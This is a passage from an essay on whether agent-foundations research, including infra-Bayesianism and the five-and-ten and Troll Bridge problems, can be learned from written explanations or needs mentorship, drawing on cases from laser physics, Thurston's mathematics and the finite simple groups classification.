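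An agent that plans ahead should always say "tails", which gives an expected reward of 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second. Saying "heads" when the coin lands heads would raise the first figure to 1 but lower the second to 0.25, making the worst case lower. But if the agent sees heads and then considers only future reward, each answer gets 0 in one of the environments. The worst cases are now equal, so the agent has no reason to follow its plan. To follow it, the agent has to remember the reward it would have expected from the coin landing tails, which is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. The original theory therefore attaches an extra number to each distribution.

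It is much harder to learn from a text whether a piece of machinery like this was the right choice. In March 2022, Abram Demski advertised a job called *Help Communicate Infrabayesianism*. A commenter said that the theory had needed a good rule for updating beliefs to get its guarantees. One of the theory's originators replied that they weren't sure. They said that an equivalent rule had appeared in the literature in 1993, that good learning algorithms seemed more important in practice, and that it wasn't clear how general the sets of distributions needed to be. Someone could master the update rule without learning that one of the theory's originators doubted its importance.

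Explanations also give little help in choosing what to prove next. Appel and Kosoy wrote in 2020 that there was plenty of "shovel-ready" work for readers who knew the right mathematics, but asked those readers to send a message and join a group reading. Two years later, a reader of their exercises asked whether there was a list of open and tractable problems.

An exchange about Gelb's post is a good example of the judgement involved. She had argued that an agent can't have a hypothesis more complex than itself. One reader objected that an agent may be able to learn which of two rules is true without being able to compute either. Suppose one rule labels a graph with the size of its largest group of points that are all connected to one another, and the other with the size of its largest group in which no two points are connected. Both are infeasible to compute for large graphs. But an agent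 that can choose the graph can tell the rules apart by asking about one in which every point is connected to every other, because the first rule gives the number of points and the second gives 1. The person who replied conceded this but called it mostly immaterial, because such cases hardly ever arise unless someone contrives them. The reader had understood the post well enough to find a valid objection, but someone else had to judge whether it was worth pursuing.

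### The people who wrote the explanations

Infra-Bayesianism began as an attempt at distillation. Appel thought that Kosoy's scattered posts on an earlier theory deserved a short, central write-up. When they worked through the details, they found that the earlier theory didn't really work, and Kosoy then found the mathematics that did. This is the best evidence in the field that trying to explain an idea can lead to new research. But Appel was working with the author of the idea, and they write that Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Appel fleshed out the proof sketches and typed everything up.

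Few people could use the sequence. One admirer called it their favourite agent foundations work of 2020 but admitted to not understanding it. Even Demski, who worked carefully through the first three posts and went back to his notes more than once, couldn't confidently apply the ideas in his own research. He had also spoken to several people who "bounced off" the sequence, and he suspected that nearly everyone did. In the comments on his advert, one reader said that Kosoy's interview on AXRP (2021) was probably the first thing on the subject they hadn't bounced off.

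Adam Shimi's *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (2021) was one of the first distillations. Shimi thought Appel and Kosoy provided intuition very well. He attributed the difficulty to the theory's complexity and its links to earlier research, which they mentioned only briefly or left implicit. He filled in some of those links and set out three assumptions behind Kosoy's work: that alignment needs more than experimental evidence, that the further guarantees must come from a mathematical theory, and that the best candidate is a theory of reinforcement learning. Readers can learn from this why Kosoy works on the problem, but not whether she is right to.

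Shimi struggled with the mathematics and wrote that he had gone back and forth between twenty Wikipedia pages. He made it easier by assuming that only finitely many outcomes are possible. The objects of the theory then become points in ordinary space, so readers need linear algebra instead of functional analysis. He didn't have a formal mentor, but Appel and Kosoy answered all his questions and commented on the draft. He was still unsure that he understood every proof. His next post in the series was about another researcher's proposal. The *Infra-Bayesianism* page on LessWrong, which indexes about seventy posts, lists nothing further by him on the theory.

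*Elementary Infra-Bayesianism*, posted in May 2022 by a blogger called Jan, was a more independent effort. Jan applied the update rule to a concrete example and found that an agent's beliefs become extremely sensitive to outliers if it cares a lot about things that its past observations make unlikely. The discovery was modest, and Jan, who had simply become curious, presented the post as his "best guess of what is going on". The index lists no later post on the theory under his name.

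Jack Parker and Connall Garrod made a series of introductory videos during a summer 2022 research fellowship in which Appel mentored them. They estimated that the team spent about 400 hours learning the theory and another 320 making the videos. Kosoy checked the more technical episodes. Parker, Garrod and Thomas Larsen, who had posted his own distillation that May, also polished Appel's problem sheet, *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (2022). The index shows no later infra-Bayesian post by Parker or Garrod, but it may have missed some because it doesn't list who wrote joint posts.

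Matolcsi went furthest beyond explanation. The theorems in his post came from Kosoy and the academic literature, but he constructed his own examples to find out how much the theorems guarantee. Suppose an agent expects its observations to be random in some stable way. Its policy could include the absurd exception of choosing the worse action for as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1. Under all the agent's hypotheses, a long alternating run is so unlikely that the exception barely lowers the policy's expected utility. But if the observations do keep alternating, the agent chooses the worse action forever. Matolcsi showed that an infra-Bayesian agent with equally simple hypotheses can have the same flaw.

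The infra-Bayesian agent does better with a more complicated pattern. Suppose the agent dislikes seeing a 1, and observation n is 1 unless n is divisible by a square larger than 1, such as 4, 9 or 25. The agent may have no hypothesis that describes this pattern exactly, but it may have one in which every fourth and every ninth observation is 0 and an imagined adversary, called Murphy, chooses the rest. Murphy could then make two-thirds of the observations 1. To produce the exact pattern, he would have to give up only about six 1s in every hundred observations. If the agent's policy made an absurd exception for that pattern, Murphy would accept that loss to exploit it, so a policy with low regret can't contain the exception.

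Matolcsi still found the guarantees "pretty weak". For example, an agent may know that a hot stove burns and expect the worst of everything else. If it then finds a coin in its pocket, and none of its hypotheses allows for such luck, it has no plan for the situation and may as well touch the stove. He considered adding hypotheses that limit how bad things can be on average, but couldn't find a way that didn't break the definition of learnability. As the next step, he suggested describing which hypotheses would be detailed enough.

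This is extending, and his judgement of where the theory falls short is partly framing. Matolcsi had a background in pure mathematics, and Kosoy mentored him and answered his questions for three months, so this work can't be credited entirely to the writing. Two months later, he argued in another post that infra-Bayesianism leads to another problem, the monotonicity principle, which roughly prevents an agent from counting anything as worse than its absence. By then he had decided to look into other approaches. He advised newcomers to try the problems in their own way before studying the theory, and regretted not doing so himself.

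Kosoy released video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda in October 2024. They may help viewers, but we can't tell from them whether explaining an agenda trains the person explaining it, because Kosoy had already created this one.

Gelb's May 2025 post was the first of five in *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which she completed that December. MIRI commissioned and paid for the work, and she continued it at CORAL, Kosoy's research group. Kosoy, who originated the theory, contributed comments and mathematical examples. The sequence begins with ordinary reinforcement learning and reaches Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has filled a box according to what it expects the agent to choose. In their own introduction, Appel and Kosoy now direct newcomers to Gelb's sequence and warn that their notation is obsolete. Gelb has therefore become the theory's main expositor.

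### How many people joined

The same index gives a rough idea of how many people have contributed to the theory. By May 2026, between six and ten named authors, not counting Kosoy and Appel, seem to have added something beyond explanation. The range is wide because titles don't always show what is new. The index also leaves out unpublished work and people who wrote posts jointly.

At least two of these people, Matolcsi and a writer who posts as Yegreg, came through MATS. Yegreg began with a MATS research sprint on quantum logic and a year later published a long piece on interpreting quantum mechanics within the theory. Marcus Ogren posted a version of one branch of the theory without the monotonicity principle, and Hanna Gabor wrote about bargaining between infra-Bayesian agents, but the index doesn't record how they came to the theory. Cole Wyeth jokes that he set out to invent his own theory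 and ended up with imprecise probability.

Two others seem more likely to have learned by explaining. Viktoria Malyasova posted an explanation of a theorem about how opinions merge in April 2022. She then tested the infra-exercises, and in March 2023 she published a piece on fixed points in population games. Someone who posts as Lorxus wrote a long "redistillation" of the theory in August 2023 and entered a research prize the following month. This order fits the claim that writing trains the writer, but people who can already do research may also be the most likely to write explanations. Neither record shows how much help the author had.

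None of the contributors is known to have become one by reading distillations alone, though nobody seems to have asked them. Matolcsi reported in early 2023 that, by Kosoy's count, only three people fully understood the original sequence. If she was counting herself and Appel, two and a half years of interviews, distillations and videos had produced at most one more such person. A contributor doesn't need to understand it fully, since Matolcsi contributed without claiming to. Gelb's sequence is a better introduction than any earlier reader had, but it is too recent to have produced many researchers.

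### Time, false confidence and errors

Olah and Carter's explanation for the shortage of distillers is also an objection to becoming one, because the hours spent explaining could go into results. The usual reply is that readers save more time than the writer spends. Sixteen viewers who each saved twenty hours would make up for Parker and Garrod's 320 hours. Explaining can also improve the research. Appel reported that one device in the theory started as a "weird hack" but followed naturally once he and Kosoy had made the mathematics as elegant as possible.

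The reply is weaker if the originators' time is the scarce resource. They answered Shimi's questions, mentored Parker, Garrod and Matolcsi, and commented on Gelb's drafts. People who had less contact with them wrote more tentative explanations. *An elementary introduction to infra-Bayesianism* (2023), for example, was aimed at a high school level and posted "80%-baked", with a warning that it might contain mistakes. A good distillation may reduce how much of an expert's time later readers need, but writing one seems to require the kind of guidance it is supposed to replace.

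Clear explanations can also make readers overconfident. Someone who has followed the coin example might conclude that an infra-Bayesian agent will be paralysed by the possibility that a meteor could kill it. Appel explained in the comments on the original sequence why this needn't happen. The agent can weigh several hypotheses by probability and assume the worst only within each. Suppose it gives 95% probability to an ordinary game in which one option is worth 0.6 and another 0.4, and 5% to a hypothesis in which it dies whatever it does, so that both options are worth 0. Overall, the options are worth 0.57 and 0.38, so the agent still chooses the first. A reader who can't work this out has understood less of the coin example than it seemed.

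The original sequence at least made such gaps obvious, so Demski knew that he couldn't apply it. A smoother text might leave readers unaware that they can't apply what they've read. No one has tested readers of any of these distillations, so we don't know how large the problem is. Appel's answer was the problem sheet, because he and his co-authors thought that "you can only go so far by reading about something without ever applying it".

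Finally, a distiller may copy an error or introduce a new one, and readers who use the distillation because they can't follow the original are poorly equipped to notice. Publishing in a forum helps with simple mistakes. One reader of the problem sheet noticed that its definition of a vector space lacked a condition, even though Appel had written the sheet and three people had polished it. Another reader tried to correct a definition but had to withdraw part of the correction because it was wrong. Readers find it harder to catch mistakes about what the theory achieves or why it needs a particular piece of machinery. In the discussion under Demski's advert, the person who questioned the claim about the update rule was one of the originators.

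## What do readers fail to pick up from the page?

Some of what readers miss, such as an originator's doubts about the infra-Bayesian update rule, would fit in an extra sentence of an introduction. Other expert knowledge is harder to write down. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for abilities that people have but can't explain, such as riding a bicycle. If doing research is like cycling, even better texts can teach a self-taught researcher only part of the skill.

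Harry Collins, a sociologist who had studied how scientists learn to build lasers, thought the term "tacit knowledge" covered too much. *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* separates relational tacit knowledge, which people could describe with effort, from two kinds that are hard to describe. Somatic tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, and nobody knows how to put it into words. A research community's sense of which results are worth having may be an example. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* calls the relational kind the key to distinguishing the other two. Proving theorems takes little bodily skill, so in agent foundations it matters whether experts simply haven't written down what they know or would struggle to do so.

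Because the field is pre-paradigmatic, readers may also be missing something that nobody knows yet. The remedy depends on why the knowledge is missing from the page. If an expert has left something out, readers can ask about it and the expert can publish the answer. If the knowledge is hard to put into writing, they probably have to practise alongside somebody who has it. Matuschak, in *Domains involving tacit knowledge often rely on apprenticeship*, gives tacit knowledge as a main reason it is hard to become a good researcher or designer from books, though his note is a few lines long and offers no evidence. If nobody has the knowledge, a mentor can't pass it on either, and somebody has to discover it.

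### What a text teaches about five and ten

The five-and-ten problem is a simple way to show where these gaps are. An agent choosing between five and ten dollars can prove that it won't take the ten. It can therefore also prove "if I take the ten, I get nothing", so it takes the five.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, identifies the steps in this reasoning that can fail. His agent looks for a provable payoff for each bill and takes the bill with the higher one. It goes wrong because it knows the order of its own search, and so knows that it would find a proof that the ten pays nothing before any proof that it pays ten dollars. If the argument worked without this knowledge, it would also prove that the agent takes the ten, and the logic would contradict itself.

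A more complicated world can make an agent more likely to find a misleading proof. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), the world runs a long computation before paying out the larger sum. A genuine proof about that sum has to include the steps of the computation, but the misleading proof can leave them out. An agent that looks first where it expects short proofs may therefore find the misleading one.

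The best-known patch is called "playing chicken with the universe". Vladimir Nesov came up with the rule, and Vladimir Slepnev (2011) built it into an agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (UDT is updateless decision theory). Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether its logic proves that it won't take some particular action. If so, it takes that action at once. The agent does this check with an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a statement has a proof.

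If the logic proved that the agent won't take the ten, the agent would take it, and the logic would have proved something false. As long as the logic proves only truths, no such proof can exist to support the misleading conditional. Nor can the logic prove two different payoffs for the same bill, because together they would prove that the agent doesn't take it. Only the true payoffs can be proved, so the agent takes the ten. The same reasoning gets the agent $1,000,000 instead of $1,000 in Newcomb's problem.

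Benson-Tilsen also proved that, for a class of simple agents that know their search order, only playing chicken is sure to work. These agents check one possible payoff at a time. An agent that first checks whether the five is worth $5 and whether the ten is worth nothing will take the five. An agent that starts by checking the highest conceivable payoff for every action is in effect playing chicken. If it could prove that it wouldn't take some action, it could also prove that the action had this highest payoff, and so it would take that action. If an agent starts with any lower payoff, there is some set of payoffs for which it misses the best action.

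A careful reader can check all of this line by line, and might reasonably conclude that the problem is solved.

### What an experienced researcher would add

An experienced researcher would point out that the rule prevents one way of getting the answer wrong but doesn't explain what "if I took the ten" means for an agent that is going to take the five. Slepnev knew this, and wrote that "silly" counterfactuals (claims about what would have happened otherwise) differ from "serious" ones in some way that he and his colleagues couldn't state exactly.

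People easily make serious claims about impossible situations. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* gives the example that if P and NP, two classes of computational problems, turned out to be the same, the internet's cryptography would fail. This claim seems sensible even if someone later proves that the classes differ. But formal logic then provides no way to distinguish it from nonsense, because anything follows from a falsehood.

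Soares and Fallenstein also consider using a decision procedure of this type to assess another agent's actions. Suppose the actions high, medium and low yield 3, 2 and 1, and the other agent always takes low. There is then a proof that the agent doesn't take medium, and so a proof that if it took medium it would get 3. A procedure that considers medium before high will pick medium as the best action. The procedure avoids this mistake with its own actions only because it can't prove which of them it won't take. It has no general way to work out what would follow from an action that nobody takes.

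Benson-Tilsen adds that the agent seems to be sabotaging its self-knowledge, that it isn't clear an agent able to rewrite itself would keep the rule, and that the rule doesn't extend easily to agents that reason with probabilities.

A problem called Troll Bridge confirms that last doubt. Abram Demski explains it in *Troll Bridge* and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can gain 10 by crossing a bridge or get 0 by not crossing. It follows a probabilistic version of the "playing chicken" rule, which makes it cross if it assigns crossing a probability of zero. If the agent crosses because of that rule, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent loses 10.

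Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to the explosion. If the agent crosses anyway, it can't be doing so for the payoff, so the rule must have made it cross, and the troll blows up the bridge. So if such a proof exists, crossing does lead to the explosion. By Löb's theorem, it does exist. The agent finds the proof and refuses to cross. Because it is certain that crossing would set off the explosion, it would refuse even if the explosion took away only a millionth of a point.

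Demski calls this a catch-22. Agents need the rule to avoid misleading proofs like the one about the ten-dollar bill, but the rule exposes them to another misleading proof. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents a similar case with payoffs of 10, 5 and 0, and attributes the problem to the proof reasoning backwards, from the agent's action to the search that must have caused it. This is valid logic, but when we ask what an action would lead to, we mean to reason forwards. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski wrote that he had not yet constructed a solution to the bridge problem.

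Experts also recognise the problem when it appears in another form. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent whose beliefs come from a kind of betting market. A rich trader bets that the ten will be worth less than the five if the agent takes the ten. The agent believes the market and takes the five. The bet is then void, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet next time.

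The obvious remedy is to make the agent occasionally try every action at random, but the agent would learn the wrong lesson from these trials. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A random theft might pay, since the interviewer can't predict it, but the interviewer would reject an applicant who was disposed to steal. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski shows that random trials and the chicken rule are closely related. The agent can take an action when it has proved that it won't, when it gives the action a zero or very low probability, or simply at random.

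In 2018, a student got much of this kind of help from a few comments. In *A simple approach to 5-and-10*, the student proposed that the agent collect every provable account of what the bills are worth and credit each bill with its highest figure. To be fooled into taking the five, the agent would need a proof that the five is worth at least ten dollars, and taking it would show that proof to be false. The person who replied, apparently Slepnev, thought the student had reinvented a result he himself had published seven years earlier. He explained that researchers had since moved to provability logic, where they didn't need the chicken rule, but had then stopped that work because the world looks less like a formula in that logic than like a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by simple rules. This was why people were now working on logical induction. Piecing this together from the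 posts themselves would have taken the student far longer.

### Unwritten, hard to write or unknown

Researchers have published nearly all of these additions somewhere, so most of them could be written down. Newcomers still had trouble finding them. Demski wrote his post because Troll Bridge had been "floating around for a while" without a good introduction. Under Slepnev's 2011 post, a reader suggested that a conditional might be silly if the easiest way to prove it is to refute its "if" part. The reply was that people had already proposed this on a mailing list, and that tweaking the logic to make some proofs longer than others could defeat it.

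*two issues with playing chicken with the universe* was written by someone who couldn't find an explanation of the rule and may have misunderstood it as a result. The post describes an agent that pictures a number just before choosing it. Given scans of the agent's brain, we can prove that it will picture a five, and that if it chose the ten it would picture a ten. The post argues that playing chicken can't help, since the agent never proves anything about its choice. But the two facts together prove that the agent doesn't choose the ten, and Slepnev's rule covers anything the logic can prove, however indirectly. The objection seems to work only against an agent with a limited proof search. Nobody pointed this out in the comments, where the only other participant was still asking why the setup was a game of chicken.

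When readers ask why someone chose a definition, the author can usually answer in a sentence or two. The oracle in Slepnev's model looks absurd, since nobody could build one. His reason for using it is that an earlier version searched for proofs up to a certain length, and that limit was arbitrary and unrelated to the problem. Soares and Fallenstein add that they are defining the best choice, not designing a practical program.

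It is harder to teach readers to notice when a formalisation no longer addresses the original question. Benson-Tilsen anticipates a reader who would avoid the problem by putting different agents into the same world and comparing their results. This gives the right answer about the bills, but he wanted to understand an agent that reasons from inside the world and may have to recognise copies of itself there. Demski and Garrabrant point out that anyone who can swap one agent for another has already solved most of the problem by separating the agent from the rest of the world. A commenter on Slepnev's post caught the same mistake in their own thinking. They first thought that the chicken rule had solved a long-standing problem about counterfactuals, then realised that their construction amounted to replacing the agent wherever it occurs in the world, which requires having already found it there.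 A text can describe these cases, but readers need practice to spot the same mistake in their own definitions.

Readers can learn only partly from the page how to tell when a patch just moves a difficulty. Demski's comparison of the chicken rule with random trials put some of that skill into words, and readers who know the comparison can ask whether a new patch also depends on keeping the agent ignorant of what it will do. They may still miss the problem when a patch fails in a new way.

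Staying with a confusion is almost entirely know-how, so nobody could do it just from reading a clear description. Johannes Mayer, who has tried to teach people alignment research, gives such a description in a comment on Manifund. He says a researcher has to notice the confusion, look at the problem from different angles when there is no obvious next step, and not give up before reaching some clarity.

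Researchers don't agree on what counts as progress in agent foundations. Altair argues in *Agent foundations* that the field is neither mathematics nor science as people usually picture them. Scientists look for theories that fit the observations and predict new ones, while mathematicians derive theorems from axioms, which needn't describe anything real. Altair wants to understand something real, but the powerful agents he cares about don't exist yet. He thinks researchers already have the information they need and lack only the understanding. He compares this with the theory of computation, which he thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked out before anyone built an electronic computer. He thinks Archimedes couldn't have, because nothing in his experience pointed to the right concepts.

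The commenter who objected that elegant mathematics usually doesn't apply to anything also doubted this comparison, because computation may be unusual in having such a neat formal definition. The commenter thought a theory of agency should be informative about humans and existing AI models, and that finding out how far they behave like agents requires data. When another reader pointed to ideas that began as pure thought, the commenter answered that they succeeded only because scientists later tested them.

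Altair began by admitting he hadn't communicated his ideas well, and hoped readers would help him understand the ideas better. He may have had tacit knowledge that he was still learning to put into words. The critic suspected instead that agent foundations is hard to explain because it doesn't make sense. A beginner would struggle to tell which is true, because in both cases an experienced person is confident of something they can't fully state. A mentor can share their own idea of progress, but it may be wrong.

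### The case against reading

Benson-Tilsen, who carefully explained the five-and-ten problem in 2014, has since become sceptical of how much reading can do. He recommends little beyond Eliezer Yudkowsky's less mathematical writing on alignment in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, which he posted as tsvibt. He thinks the field has failed to solve its problems, state them well, choose between them or notice which important ones it has left out, so newcomers have no list of the real problems to study. "You cannot read the understanding that you need," he writes, so people will have to work it out for themselves.

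He bases this on about a decade of trying to solve the problem, and on mentoring a number of people with what he calls unknown success. He wrote the piece quickly and says he offers no evidence or justification for its advice, so the advice is one experienced person's opinion.

His argument is convincing about knowledge that nobody has. In 2021, neither a text nor a mentor could have told a reader how to get past Troll Bridge, since Demski didn't know, so this is no reason to prefer a mentor to a reading list. The argument is weaker about knowledge that experts have and could write down, and his own work is good evidence against it. His 2014 paper contains a proof, a patch and several reasons to distrust the patch. Demski thinks he may also have invented the story of the troll, without which the problem was much harder to understand.

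Benson-Tilsen might answer that none of this is the understanding he means. In the comments, he compares solving alignment to trying to reach the moon from Ancient Greece. He says most agent foundations work is like mathematicians playing around, which eventually leads to calculus but takes a very long time. If he is right, someone could learn from texts how to follow and even extend the research without getting much closer to solving alignment. He still tells newcomers to study what others have learned, because so few people build on it, but to defer to those others as little as possible. He objects to treating reading as a way to find out what the problem is.

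Mayer is more concerned with how reading affects people's effort. In early 2026 he commented that AFFINE's proposal for a seminar relied too much on studying existing work. When he taught alignment research, his main difficulty was getting people to seriously try the hard problems. Some became absorbed in a tractable problem that didn't matter much, and others studied mathematics or read all of Kosoy's work. He doesn't think such reading is bad in itself, but he thinks people use it as an "escape mechanism". Linear algebra may be hard, but the learner at least knows what to do next.

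Mateusz Bagiński, one of the seminar's organisers, had been a research fellow under Benson-Tilsen in 2024. He agreed that it is difficult to stay focused on the real problem, and said the organisers intended to teach this. He still wanted participants to start with existing work, because it would show them which lines of thought predictably fail and why. He also planned to put a lot of effort into teaching research skills, but didn't expect most people to acquire them.

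The five-and-ten problem mostly supports Bagiński. Someone who has understood Troll Bridge is unlikely to spend months on another version of the chicken rule, whereas the student in 2018 spent time reinventing a seven-year-old result. But the student gained something by doing so. They asked what was wrong with each of the later theories and used the faults to try to invent the next one. Matolcsi, too, wished he had tried the problems himself before studying infra-Bayesianism. People may learn more from an account of a failed approach if they have already tried something like it. If so, Mayer and Bagiński disagree mainly about which should come first.

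Neither Mayer nor Bagiński gave any figures. Mayer didn't report how many people he had taught or what became of them. His students avoided the hard problems even though they had a teacher, so his experience doesn't show that a mentor would cure the habit, though somebody reading alone has nobody to point it out. Bagiński's defence of reading applies only to failures that somebody has understood and explained, which for the chicken rule took several people and a number of years.

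## What happened in other sciences when people had only the papers?

The evidence from agent foundations is mostly testimony, but other sciences offer cases with clearer outcomes, such as whether a laser worked. None of these cases directly compares people who had a reading list with people who had a supervisor, but several show what readers could and couldn't do without an expert's help.

### Lasers and sapphire

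In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed laboratories trying to copy a new gas laser. Earlier gas lasers worked only at low pressure, because at higher pressures the current jumped across the gas in an arc instead of spreading evenly. The new laser avoided this by sending very short pulses across the tube. A Canadian defence laboratory got one working in 1968 and announced it in early 1970.

In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building the laser. He asked each one who else was working on it. He then sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked grant applications and searched for papers that cited the original work, but found no others. He interviewed people at all seven laboratories, and later at the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain.

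Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. He doesn't say how many tried, so we can't work out a failure rate. The laboratories that learned to build one did so through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff with a laboratory that already had a working laser. People told him about two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed.

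Part of the trouble was secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that its articles always included enough to prove that it had done the work, but never enough for anyone else to repeat it. But even experts who shared freely often failed to help, because they didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A British group found it impossible to machine. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

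In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives a simpler example. Someone who had seen the laser would build a frame to hold a heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. But someone with only the circuit diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, making the wire to the electrode too long for the laser to work. One sentence could have prevented this mistake if anybody had realised that readers needed it.

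Collins's later study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), gives a better idea of how long such problems can last. A crystal's quality factor measures how long it rings after being struck. For about twenty years, physicists in Moscow had been reporting quality factors of up to 400 million for sapphire, but groups in the United States, Australia and Scotland couldn't get above about 50 million.

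In the summer of 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow. The Glasgow group still had no high reading. They then tried twenty ways of suspending a piece of sapphire that the Russian had left them, and reached only about 20 million. When they told him, he checked his notebooks and replied that this piece wasn't as good as he had said. They could reasonably have given up, but they kept trying because working beside him had convinced them that he was careful and honest. During his second visit, in June 1999, they passed 100 million. One of them later repeated the measurement at Stanford without any of the Russians present.

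The Russian's tricks included greasing the suspension thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, according to a passage from Collins that the blog Nintil quotes. A paper could mention this, but it could less easily give readers the confidence to continue after months of failure. Collins thinks papers could do some of this by reporting how many months and attempts a result took, and how often experienced people still fail. People who write up theoretical research could do the same with little effort, and a beginner who had spent three weeks on one lemma would then know whether that was normal.

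### Thurston's two subjects

A mathematical paper can contain every step of a proof and still be hard to learn from. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston estimated that a mathematician can often explain a new proof to a colleague in the same subfield in minutes. The same proof takes an hour to present in a talk, and fifteen or twenty pages to write as a paper, which colleagues need hours or days to understand. Conversation is faster because people draw pictures and concentrate on whatever the listener finds difficult, whereas the writer of a paper translates ideas into symbols that the reader has to translate back.

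Thurston learned this partly from what happened to his first subject, foliations. A foliation divides a space into layers, like the pages of a closed book. He quickly proved several dramatic theorems, including one that determines which spaces have foliations, and published the most important in respectable papers. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the subject, and graduate students stopped studying it. Thurston thought good questions remained. He blamed the decline on his papers, which assumed a background few readers shared, and on the impression that he would prove everything worth proving before anyone else could get credit for it.

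He behaved differently when he moved on to three-dimensional spaces. He had conjectured that all of them have a certain kind of geometric structure, and had proved this for a large class. Few topologists knew the geometry he was using. He wrote notes for a graduate course and mailed them every couple of months to a list that grew to about 1,200 people. He also gave many talks, and a 1980 summer workshop brought together mathematicians from several of the subfields he had drawn on. Readers set up seminars to study the notes, and typically told him that the notes were beautiful but that their seminar had spent three weeks on the details of one section. By his account, many mathematicians eventually gained a working understanding of his ideas, and the subject flourished.

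This comparison involves one mathematician and two subjects, and he changed several things at once. Besides explaining more, he travelled, answered questions and left more theorems for others to prove. He was also better known by then, and three-dimensional geometry may have been a richer subject. He was not a neutral witness either. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that he was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised his work on three-dimensional spaces as an insight with "beautiful but insufficient hints" and no fully published proof.

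The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference came from better writing, though it makes it plausible that correct, published proofs can leave a subject with few people to continue it. But the notes were written material too, and 1,200 people wanted them. They seem to have worked for trained mathematicians who studied them together and could write to the author, which is more help than a solitary reader gets.

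### Rewriting the longest proof

Nearly twenty years later, Thurston still insisted that mathematics exists only in a living community that spreads understanding, as quoted in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019). Mathematicians feared that one such community, the people who understood the classification of finite simple groups, might die out.

A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. Each belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The original proof of this takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). In 2015, Scientific American described an effort to rescue the proof before it effectively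 vanished. The people who could find their way through the articles were getting old, and few younger mathematicians were replacing them.

Daniel Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon had already started on a second proof of the classification of finite simple groups, simpler and largely self-contained. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume came out. By 2023 Lyons, Solomon and a later co-author, Inna Capdeboscq, had brought the number of volumes to ten, with more in preparation. The whole proof was expected to take about 5,000 pages, but the published volumes already reach that length if we include two by Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith that are part of the plan. These experts evidently didn't think the original articles were enough for their successors. Nobody has tested whether the new volumes are enough, since that would require a generation of readers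 who learn the proof without the experts' help.

The experts' unwritten knowledge wasn't entirely reliable either. Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, but he had been misinformed about one large case. Aschbacher and Smith didn't fill the gap until 2004, with a 1,221-page proof. Even a well-informed supervisor in the 1980s could have told a student that the theorem was proved when it wasn't.

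In October 2026, Axiom released a computer-checked version of the original proof. Engineers and mathematicians had directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce its 43.1 million lines of code. The agents had to depart from the published record in 34 noteworthy places. The most serious departure concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. A Chinese news report, Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), dates the faulty proof to 1986 and says Axiom worked with Lyons and Solomon on the repair, which used a theory Solomon had developed in 1976.

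The articles therefore contained nearly everything needed to show that the theorem is true, at least for AI agents directed by mathematicians. Fixing the worst gap apparently still required two people who had worked on the classification for decades. The computer-checked proof also removes one reason for the rescue effort, because confidence in the theorem no longer depends on anyone's memory. But people can't learn to do group theory by reading 43 million lines of code, so the new volumes are still useful for teaching.

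Something similar happened in mathematical physics. In the 1980s, Tadeusz Balaban developed techniques for putting Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe several of the fundamental forces, on a firm mathematical footing. His programme was so complicated that nobody completed it for more than thirty years. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official statement of the problem, says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. In October 2026, an OpenAI model proved the result by building on Balaban's techniques. His papers evidently contained usable ideas, but not enough people had taken up his programme to finish it. Other physicists may have needed a teacher, or may just have preferred easier problems.

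### Better supervisors and worse ones

Statisticians can study many more researchers than historians can, but they have to account for selection. Able students and good supervisors choose each other, so the students might have done well anyway.

Yifang Ma, Satyam Mukherjee and Brian Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, studied whether people who do prizewinning research can pass on the ability. They used records of nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who had published more than a million papers between 1960 and 2017. To limit selection effects, they matched students who trained with a future prizewinner before the prize with students whose mentors had similar records and reputations at the time. The future prizewinners' students were two to four times as likely to win prizes themselves, enter the US National Academy of Sciences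 or become stars in their fields. The most successful students worked on original topics rather than their mentors' topics, and wrote only a small share of their papers with their mentors.

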